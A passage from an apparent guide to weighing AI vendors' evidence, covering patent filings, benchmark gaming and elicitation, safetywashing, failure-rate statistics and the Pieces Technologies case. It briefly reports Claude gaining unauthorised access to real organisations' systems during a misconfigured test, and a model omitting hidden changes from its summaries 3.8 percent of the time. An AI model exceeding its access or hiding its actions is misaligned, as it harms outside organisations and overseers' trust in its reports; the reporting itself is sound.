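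Defenders of the patent system reply that an examiner decides whether an applicant may exclude others from using an idea, which can be done on paper without testing a product. Regulators of medical devices and laboratories are responsible for checking whether a blood test is accurate, and federal laboratory inspectors found serious faults at Theranos. If the patent office had to test every invention, it would need laboratories for every branch of technology. Inventors would wait years longer, and those who couldn't afford a prototype might get no patent.

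Both sides agree that nobody at the patent office tested the Theranos machines, which is the fact that matters to a buyer. The defenders are right that the office never promised to test them, but that also means investors should have given the patents no weight as evidence of accuracy. Later events showed that holding a patent is separate from having a technology that works. Theranos closed in 2018, and its patents passed to a lender, Fortress Investment Group. In 2020 a company that Fortress had set up used two of them to sue BioFire, whose diagnostic tests worked.

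### Ninety-nine provisional applications

Small AI vendors now use patent filings in a similar way. On March 2, 2026, Gene Salvatore, founder and sole inventor of a project called the Agentic Operating System, published *We filed 99 patents for deterministic AI governance(Prior Art vs. RLHF)* (genesalvatore, 2026), which announced a way to control AI agents. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.) According to the post, the "patents" in the title are provisional applications, which patent offices do not examine.

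Salvatore argues that training only makes a model likely to behave well, and that "a statistical disposition is not a security boundary." In his design, the language model can act only by sending requests to a separate program, which blocks a request if it breaks any of a fixed set of rules and logs each decision in a form that is hard to alter. This is a reasonable idea, because a fixed program will give the same answer to the same request, while a language model may not.

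The post contains no test data. Salvatore does not say how many requests the program has judged, whether anyone has tried to get around it, or how often it blocks something harmless. He links to a longer manifesto and a public registry of the filings. *The 13 Minutes That Started Everything* (genesalvatore), his later essay on the project's origins, has no test results either, though in it he directs readers who want "receipts" to a separate evidence page.

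According to the essay, a software crash on New Year's Eve 2025 wiped out the working memory of an AI agent he was using, and he found a way to rebuild it from logs and saved files. Ten days later he had filed 38 provisional applications, and over the following month he brought the total to 99. The number of filings is little evidence of testing, because one person working with AI agents can write applications much faster than anyone could run careful trials of 99 inventions. The speed isn't evidence that the design fails, either.

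Salvatore also writes that he put humanitarian restrictions into the patent claims so that nobody can legally use the technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He can't enforce this with provisional applications, because only a granted patent lets its owner sue. Even in a granted patent, the restriction could leave weapons makers free to use the technology. A patent lets its owner stop others from doing only what the claims describe, so a weapons maker wouldn't infringe a claim that covers only peaceful uses. Salvatore could get closer to his aim by claiming the technology broadly and refusing to license it to weapons makers.

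The first 38 applications reach their 12-month limit in January 2027. If Salvatore files full applications based on them, examiners will read his descriptions for the first time, but they still won't run the program.

### What a patent offers, and what stays secret

Unlike most whitepapers, a published patent gives outsiders a dated description that is detailed enough, in principle, for a skilled person to build the invention. The vendor cannot quietly rewrite that description if the product disappoints. A university laboratory could use it to work out how the safety layer is supposed to function and where it might be weak, or try to build its own version.

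A laboratory that builds a patented invention to test it takes some legal risk. A US patent lets its owner stop others from making or using the invention, and Freilich notes that the exception for research is uncertain enough to discourage some research. The laboratory would also be testing its own version, which may differ from the vendor's product.

A vendor has to publish its invention to get a patent, so it can't also claim that the mechanism is secret. If the patent explains how the layer compares outputs with a list of rules, the vendor can't refuse to discuss that comparison on grounds of confidentiality. It may still be able to keep other information confidential.

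The argument doesn't extend to everything in the product, however, because enablement applies only to the invention as claimed, and a skilled person only has to be able to make it work. The vendor can usually meet that standard without revealing its model's weights, training data or the thresholds it uses for customers. US law does require inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 courts have been unable to cancel a patent over a failure to do so. A vendor with only a provisional application may have disclosed nothing to the public, since the patent office does not publish provisional applications. The public can normally read one only after a later published application or patent relies on it.

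A vendor can patent a technology and keep other material about it confidential. For the agent gate, MVG's *Patents & licensing* tells prospective licensees that they can request a package of material, including an "evidence pack", under a non-disclosure agreement. Those who sign may see test results, but everyone else has only the patent, which contains none.

Vendors sometimes say that they cannot explain a product because the patent is still pending. This is a weak excuse for anything already in the filing, because the filing has secured the date. USPTO's guide lists immediate commercial promotion, "with greater security against having the invention stolen", as an advantage of a provisional application. A vendor that publishes and then misses the 12-month deadline may lose the right to a patent, and the filing doesn't protect any improvements made since. Neither risk prevents the vendor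 from reporting how many dangerous answers the layer missed in a test.

### How to look up a filing and read it

A buyer can check most patent claims in an hour or so, without a lawyer.

1. Ask the vendor for the number. The agent gate has three useful specimens. Its provisional application is 63/776,231, the full application that led to the grant is 19/404,229, and the patent is 12,608,476. If the office has not published the filing, the buyer can ask for the official filing receipt and a copy of the text, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

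2. Check the status and dates. Patent Center, the USPTO's online system, shows whether a published application is pending, abandoned or granted, and Google Patents is easier to search. The gate's provisional application dates from March 23, 2025, so "patent pending" was accurate from that day, almost 13 months before the grant. An old grant may no longer be in force, because the owner has to pay fees three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after it to keep the patent alive.

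3. Read the claims before the summary. Claim 1 is usually the broadest, and every element in it counts. Claim 1 of the gate patent requires a permit check in a hardware driver, in a device's firmware or in the software that runs virtual machines. If a vendor cited this patent for a product that only filters a chatbot's text, the patent would describe something else. Buyers should also look for the safety property from the whitepaper. A claim to "a system that compares an output with a policy" contains no promise about how many harmful outputs the system catches.

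4. Read the correspondence with the examiner, which Patent Center also provides. If the examiner doubted that the invention worked, the applicant may have answered with real test results. This is uncommon. Freilich read the files of 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and that examiners had at some point rejected for lack of utility or enablement, and none of the files discussed those examples.

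5. Check the tense of anything that looks like a result. "The filter blocked 994 of 1,000 requests" reports a test, and the applicant risks a fraud finding if it never happened. "The filter blocks 99.4 percent of requests" may be a prediction. Software patents seldom have a separate section of examples, so the numbers may be anywhere in the text, including in sample records and diagrams. For each one, the buyer can ask the vendor who measured it, on which version and when.

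## What does a benchmark score reported by the vendor show?

A benchmark score is stronger evidence than a patent filing, because someone has at least run the product. It shows how one version of a system, set up in one way, performed on one set of tasks. The vendor chooses the version, the setup and often the benchmark, and each choice can change the score a lot even if everything the vendor reports is true.

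### How a score is made

To produce a score, a vendor picks a version of the model, writes the prompt for each task, and decides which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. The vendor then grades the answers and combines the grades into one number.

A retest of a Meta benchmark measured how much several of these choices matter. The benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, was released in 2024 and includes tests of whether a model can find and exploit memory errors in short programs. The model received a program's entire source code and had to reply with one input that would exploit the error, without first running the program or writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

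Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, first repeated Meta's method and got a similar result, 0.02. They then gave the models a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts, and up to 16 steps in which to reason and correct mistakes. They also varied other settings:

| What changed | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts instead of one | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 |
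| Tools and room to reason, still one attempt | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| One extra sentence in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.26 | Up to 0.72 |
| A more consistent crash detector | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Removal of an unintended easy solution | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Tools and room to reason helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than extra attempts did. With those tools and ten attempts, it scored 1.00. The extra sentence told Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, that the program contained a vulnerability it needed to exploit. Meta's prompt had not mentioned this. The last two rows come from a second set of tests, in which the model passes by making a program crash. Some of those programs had a flaw that made them much easier to crash than Meta had intended, so part of the high score came from a fault in the test.

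Vendors can count attempts by different conventions, and the choice affects the score. A model that solves a task 10 percent of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 65 percent of the time. Anthropic used several conventions when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. For two science and maths benchmarks, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* also reports results in which the model wrote 256 answers and a scoring model picked the best. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* counts most hacking challenges as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, but its result for software problems is an average over single attempts. Any of these conventions can be reasonable if the reader knows which one applies.

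A reported score also depends on how the vendor combines results from repeated runs. Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet remove duplicate entries from a dataset 30 times and graded each run with an F1 score, which penalises both missed duplicates and false matches. The median was 70.2 percent, and four of the 30 runs passed Anthropic's 80 percent threshold for success. A vendor could truthfully report that the model typically scores 70 percent, that it succeeds in 13 percent of runs, or that it "can solve" the task.

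Even the 70 percent looks better than it is, because a program that copied the input file unchanged would score about 67 percent. Anthropic published that baseline. A vendor that publishes no baseline, or only an obviously weak one, can make a trivial result look impressive. A buyer of a safety layer might ask how a simple list of forbidden words would have scored on the same test.

### Picking the best of many versions

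Suppose a company trains ten equally good versions of a safety layer. Their test scores vary by chance around 80, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 83 on average. If the company publishes only that score, it reports a real result, but a rival with one equally good product would score about 80 and rank lower.

The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by asking people to compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could privately test several unreleased variants there and publish a rating only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants tested by Meta between January and March 2025, 10 by Google and one by Reka, a small start-up.

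Two identical copies of one model, submitted to test how much luck could affect the ratings, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the identical copies' scores meant nothing because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company that advertises first place may be relying on a difference just as small. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024.

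The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fall to zero as new votes arrived. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena needs people to trust its ratings.

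LMArena is right that new votes gradually correct a rating that started too high by luck. Under its May 2025 policy, a rating is "provisional" if the company tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. Most benchmarks, however, have a fixed set of questions, so a lucky score on them isn't corrected in this way.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

A company can also submit a version of its model that it has tuned for the test. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, gave a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this rating put Maverick in second place.

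The public could not download that version. LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the rating. They showed longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In LMArena's ratings, the downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

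Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI work, denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules.

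In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers. Reporting the scores together still misleads buyers, since they can't get a single model that achieves them all.

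### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, because they train on enormous amounts of web text and many benchmarks are online. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals. A safety layer could likewise learn to block the harmful requests in a public benchmark but miss the same requests when they are reworded.

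Answers can also leak during the test if the model has web access. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In March 2026, after a better detector found nine more answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached in an unintended way, Anthropic marked them wrong and lowered the model's best single-agent score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. For one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores, Anthropic instead blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 problems. The model solved eight of them again, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9 percent. Both methods are defensible, and the difference here is small.

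A developer can tune a model to a benchmark without seeing the questions, by training on material that resembles them. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of LMArena data. When the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show what would happen with human voters. But the safety benchmark a vendor prefers is more likely to resemble ArenaHard, with fixed prompts and an automatic grader.

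Test designers can make both problems less likely by keeping some questions secret or replacing them regularly. An outsider who wants to check a published score can write new questions for the same reason.

### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI unveiled its model o3 in December 2024 and announced that it could solve more than 25 percent of them, when no other model came close. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for the version of o3 that OpenAI had since released. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, and Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10*, reported that this version solved about 10 percent.

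BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes several possible explanations from Epoch AI for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems, and Epoch AI's newer one had 290. The different problems can hardly explain the whole gap. If the new set contained all the old problems and o3 had failed every added one, a score of 25 percent would have dropped only to about 16 percent.

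The models were also different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was "a different model" tuned for chat and product use, and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the score of over 25 percent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives an example of such settings on a different benchmark. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation tested o3 with 6 samples per task and with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing.

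OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10 percent, so the company had not published a false number. But it had led with the higher score, which came from a setup that customers could not buy, and most readers would not have noticed the difference.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has the problems and solutions for all but 50. A reader could not rule out from o3's score that OpenAI had trained the model on these questions, though its access to them is not evidence that it did.

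OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results had already differed for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's figure as over 32 percent and Epoch AI's as 11 percent, and quotes Epoch AI as saying, "We lack full insight into their methods."

These scores are now out of date as measures of ability. Models had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. The reasons for the gap still apply to any benchmark that a vendor and an outsider run with different setups.

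### When a low score is good news

OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, so it had good reason to help o3 do its best. But on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, a developer hopes for a low score, because that lets it say the model is safe to release, perhaps with fewer safeguards.

A benchmark score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show what it can do. If they give the model poor tools or stop after one attempt, it may score below its real ability, and they may report it as safer than it is. This can happen without any dishonesty. A team that gets a surprisingly bad maths score will look for a bug in its setup, but it has less reason to look when a hacking score is reassuringly low.

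Meta concluded from the low scores on CyberSecEval 2 that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests later rose from 0.05 to 1.00 when it was given a debugger and ten attempts. A real attacker could have done the same, so the low scores could not support Meta's conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right, since Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta also tested other companies' models, and the low scores made those look safe too.

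Meta's next version, CyberSecEval 3, acknowledged the lack of tools and written reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method. Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyses AI companies' safety tests, points this out in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*.

Another gap appeared on RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR that gives models research engineering tasks. Anthropic ran a modified version of four of the tasks for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. A score of 0 meant that the model did no better than a solution it received at the start, and 1 meant that it matched a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman compares three results on these tasks:

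| Model | Tester | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Anthropic | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | METR, earlier | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.24 |

The two testers' results for the same model differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects weak elicitation, but he says that METR's way of reporting results is complicated and that he had not investigated it, so some of the gap may come from how each group combined its runs. This comparison is weaker evidence than the retest of CyberSecEval 2, in which Glazunov and Brand reproduced the original scores before changing the setup.

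The number of attempts can matter as much to a score as the tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of whether a model could do AI research, counting one attempt per task. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic originally planned to count dangerous tasks as passed if a model succeeded in any of ten tries, because somebody could probably improve a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time. It later used single attempts for some of these tests. Stein-Perlman prefers the earlier rule, though he notes that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees.

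Outsiders often cannot tell how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each report included some useful details the others lacked, but all three fell short in giving examples of the test material and listing the elicitation conditions in detail.

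Developers also might not say which score would worry them. On three of four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats but had not reached that point, and Stein-Perlman could find no explanation of how OpenAI reached that conclusion. Secrecy can be reasonable in this field. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results for biological tests because it considers them too sensitive to publish, but it shares its complete assessment with outside testers.

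The invented vendor's 99.9 percent similarly depends on how hard the simulated users try to get past the safety layer. If each made one clumsy request and then gave up, the layer would score far higher than it would against a determined attacker.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark may measure the wrong thing even when a vendor runs it honestly and with great effort. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for this fault, which is called a lack of construct validity. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. They used a language model to screen out the clearly irrelevant papers, which left 522. Then 29 experts checked those by hand and kept 445.

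For each benchmark, the experts recorded how its designers had defined the property, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions. The main weaknesses were:

- **Definitions.** About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring. Almost half of those definitions were contested, as is common with properties such as "harmlessness".
- **Tasks.** Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took all their questions from datasets that happened to be readily available.
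- **Statistics.** Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most rankings came with no indication of whether luck could explain them.
- **Justification.** Only 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did.

These figures involve a good deal of judgement. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only benchmarks from peer-reviewed conferences. Those that companies release without outside review might well be worse.

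*Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models, and those trained with more computing power, tended to score higher. A company could therefore build a bigger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

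If a chatbot's safety score rises because the model has become more knowledgeable, the score gives little information beyond what a general ability test would. It also gives no assurance about dangers that grow with ability, such as skill at hacking. The improvement can still be useful. If the chatbot recommends fewer wrong drug doses, patients benefit whether or not the vendor has a safety team.

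### The case for self-reporting

Developers have good reasons to test their own systems. They know the systems best, can test them before release, when a warning is most useful, and can run versions that outsiders normally never see. For its biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used a version without safeguards where one was available, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. An outsider with an ordinary customer account could not use such a version and might get a misleadingly low score. Anthropic also revised its prompts after studying the model's failures. Epoch AI's result for o3 may have understated what the model could do with better software around it.

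Some developers also publish unfavourable results. Anthropic lowered its own BrowseComp scores by fractions of a point, a change few outsiders would have noticed. Its transparency pages also include results from a test of whether its models would disclose changes they had hidden from the user. When asked to summarise its work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2 percent of the time and left them out the other 3.8 percent.

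On the same pages, Anthropic gives scores for eight kinds of misleading behaviour and warns that the scores include sessions in which the behaviour was unlikely to come up. They are therefore most useful for comparing models with each other. Disclosing a limitation that makes low rates less impressive is a reason to trust a developer's account of its methods more, although outsiders still cannot see the results it chose not to publish.

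### What "ranks first" leaves out

The specimen vendor says that its safety layer "ranks first on a public safety benchmark". A buyer would need to ask:

- Which benchmark is it, what does it count as safe, and do more capable models score higher on it anyway?
- Which version of the layer took the test, on top of which model, and can customers buy that combination?
- How many versions did the vendor try, and on how many other benchmarks did it not come first?
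- Which products did it beat, and when? First place among three entries in 2024 would mean little.
- How large was the lead over second place, and could luck explain it?
- Who tested the competing products, and did they get the same settings and the same number of attempts?
- Could the vendor have trained or tuned the layer on the benchmark's questions?
- How hard did the test try to get harmful outputs past the layer?
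- How many harmless outputs did the layer block, and how would a simple word filter have done?

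## How much can tests and simulations run inside the company prove?

Anyone with access to a public benchmark can try to repeat a vendor's score. Vendors also run tests on private data or with simulated users, which nobody outside the company can repeat, and publish only the result. The number of trials still limits what such a test can prove about rare failures, so a reader can work out the most it could have shown.

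### The rule of three

If a vendor runs its product 100 times and sees no failures, the product may never fail, or the vendor may have been lucky. A product that fails one time in 50 would still pass all 100 runs about 13 percent of the time.

If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent and solve for p:

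> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 3 percent for 100 runs and 0.03 percent for 10,000.

Stanford (2026) reported doctors' feedback on 100 of the hospital discharge summaries that an AI tool drafted during a trial. About 2 percent contained hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements generated by the model, and nobody reported severe harm. This is encouraging, but even if those 100 were a fair sample, as many as 3 in 100 of the tool's summaries overall could have the potential for severe harm.

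The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. A vendor that claims a failure rate of less than 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is three divided by the claimed rate.

### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, made software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. In August 2023 it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for more than 72,000 hospital patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1 percent (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company guaranteed a low rate in its contracts. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries.

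The company later advertised a rate below 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure. A few doctors could read the 3,000 summaries needed to support the 2023 claim, but the later claim needs about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. A rate of one in a million would need 3 million, three times as many as the software had written when Amarasingham mentioned that rate.

A single severe error doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the number of summaries that somebody has to check:

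| Severe errors found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Summaries needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050,000 |

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That was enough for testing, but how much the tests can prove depends on how many summaries somebody checked and how many errors the checking would have caught.

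A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that a second AI compares randomly selected summaries with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and that a physician then reviews and corrects the flagged summaries. This is a sensible way to save doctors' time, but the physician sees only what the second AI flags. The company needs about 374,000 summaries with no error found if the whole process catches 80 percent of severe errors, and about 600,000 if it catches half.

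Pieces would therefore have to measure how many errors its checking misses. Errors this rare would probably not turn up even if doctors read a few thousand unflagged summaries. Pieces could plant errors in summaries and count how many the second AI finds, but it may catch planted errors more reliably than natural ones.

Full human review would be very labor-intensive. Clinical Trials Arena reports a study in which a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. Some of the researchers worked for Mendel, whose hallucination-detection system the study used, so they had an interest in showing that human review is slow. A doctor looking only for severe errors would also be much faster, but even at five minutes per summary, the job would take one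 person more than 12 years of full-time work.

The summaries may not be independent, either. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each, and a wrong diagnosis in Monday's summary could easily reappear in Tuesday's. A reviewer could avoid this by reading only one summary per patient, but 72,000 summaries would be far too few to support a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law. According to his office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (September 18, 2024), at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data. The office said the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety.

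The release contains no error rate of its own and no account of how investigators reached this view. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the state had held an interview and received extensive documents on the company's risk classification, metrics and calculations. The attorney general's office did not respond when the publication asked how it had investigated.

The Texas Attorney General and Pieces settled through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", with no fine. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The agreement also bars unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and testing. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* lists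 documents that Pieces must give its customers, including an account of known risks and of anything hospital staff need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

With the definition and the method, a hospital's own statisticians could judge the figure, though they should also ask how many summaries the company had checked. An auditor's report would save them that work and keep the company's methods confidential, but the hospital would have to trust the auditor.

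Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the press release misrepresented the agreement, and that the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. The Stanford trial supports the last point. A physician rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers then found that it posed no risk. If doctors can disagree that much about one summary, two honest companies could report very different rates of "severe" errors for the same product.

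The agreement runs for five years, though it can end after one. Smarter Technologies (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had acquired Pieces and was launching a new product, SmarterNotes. The case ended without establishing the true error rate. The rate Pieces advertised may have been right, but readers of the advertisement could not have known without being told how many summaries were checked and what share of errors the checks caught.

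### Ten failures in 10,000 conversations

The invented safety layer makes a more modest claim than Pieces did. If each of its 10,000 simulated conversations contained one harmful output and the layer missed ten, an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent, provided that the conversations were independent. ("Exact" means that the calculation uses the binomial distribution directly, which matters when failures are few.)

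But vendors seldom write 10,000 conversations by hand. Suppose a program made them from 50 templates, with 200 conversations per template that differ only in the drug's name or the patient's age. If the layer misses one conversation about mixing painkillers with alcohol, it will probably miss others like it. Statisticians express this similarity as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the conversations in a template are independent and 1 if they all have the same result. With n conversations in groups of m, the effective sample size is:

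> n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is only 0.1, the 10,000 conversations contain as much information as about 478 independent ones (10,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)). The upper end of the interval then rises from 0.18 percent to around 1 percent, so the vendor's "99.9%" would be compatible with a layer that misses one harmful output in 100.

Running the program for longer would not solve this. With 50 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample cannexceed 500, even with a million conversations. Writing more templates helps much more, because 500 templates with 20 conversations each would give an effective sample of about 3,400. A buyer should therefore ask how many templates the vendor used and how many failures came from each. If all ten failures came from one template, the layer has a specific weakness that can't be seen in the overall rate.

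If the vendor fixes the ten failures, runs the same 10,000 conversations again and reports no failures, it can't use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 0.03 percent, because it chose the fixes to pass those conversations. It needs new conversations to find out whether the fixes also work on requests that its engineers haven't seen.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

These intervals reflect only chance variation in the conversations drawn from the vendor's own generator. They do not account for differences between simulated and real patients. A larger test would narrow the intervals without making the simulated patients more realistic.

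Engineers in older fields have faced the same problem. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of how long a heart valve will last. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in 2023 with guidance that covers models based on physics or biology, but not purely data-driven ones such as machine learning. The guidance therefore does not apply to simulated chatbot users, but an AI vendor could answer much the same questions about its simulations.

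Under the standard, a developer first states the question the simulation should help answer and its "context of use", meaning what the simulation will be used for and what other evidence there will be. The more a decision depends on the simulation, and the worse the consequences of getting it wrong, the stronger the evidence for the simulation must be. A vendor needs little proof that simulated conversations are realistic if it uses them to choose between two early designs, but far more if the results will lead a hospital to stop having nurses review the chatbot's answers.

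The next step is code verification, which checks that the software does what its designers intended. For the safety layer, the vendor might confirm that the program counts a blocked answer as blocked, that the automatic grader agrees with nurses about which outputs are harmful, and that a crashed conversation doesn't count as a success. Even large developers have got this kind of work wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which an outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and in four incidents it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

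Validation means comparing the simulation's results with real outcomes. A good example is VICTRE, a simulated trial that a team at the FDA published in 2018. It compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which combines breast X-rays from several angles. The researchers generated 2,986 virtual patients, put growths or calcium deposits into some of them, simulated the X-rays and had a program read the images. Then they compared the results with those of a clinical trial that had used real patients and radiologists.

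Both trials measured how much better tomosynthesis was at distinguishing patients with lesions from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the difference between the two methods, with the standard error, a measure of how much chance could have moved the result, in brackets:

| Type of lesion | Simulated trial | Clinical trial |
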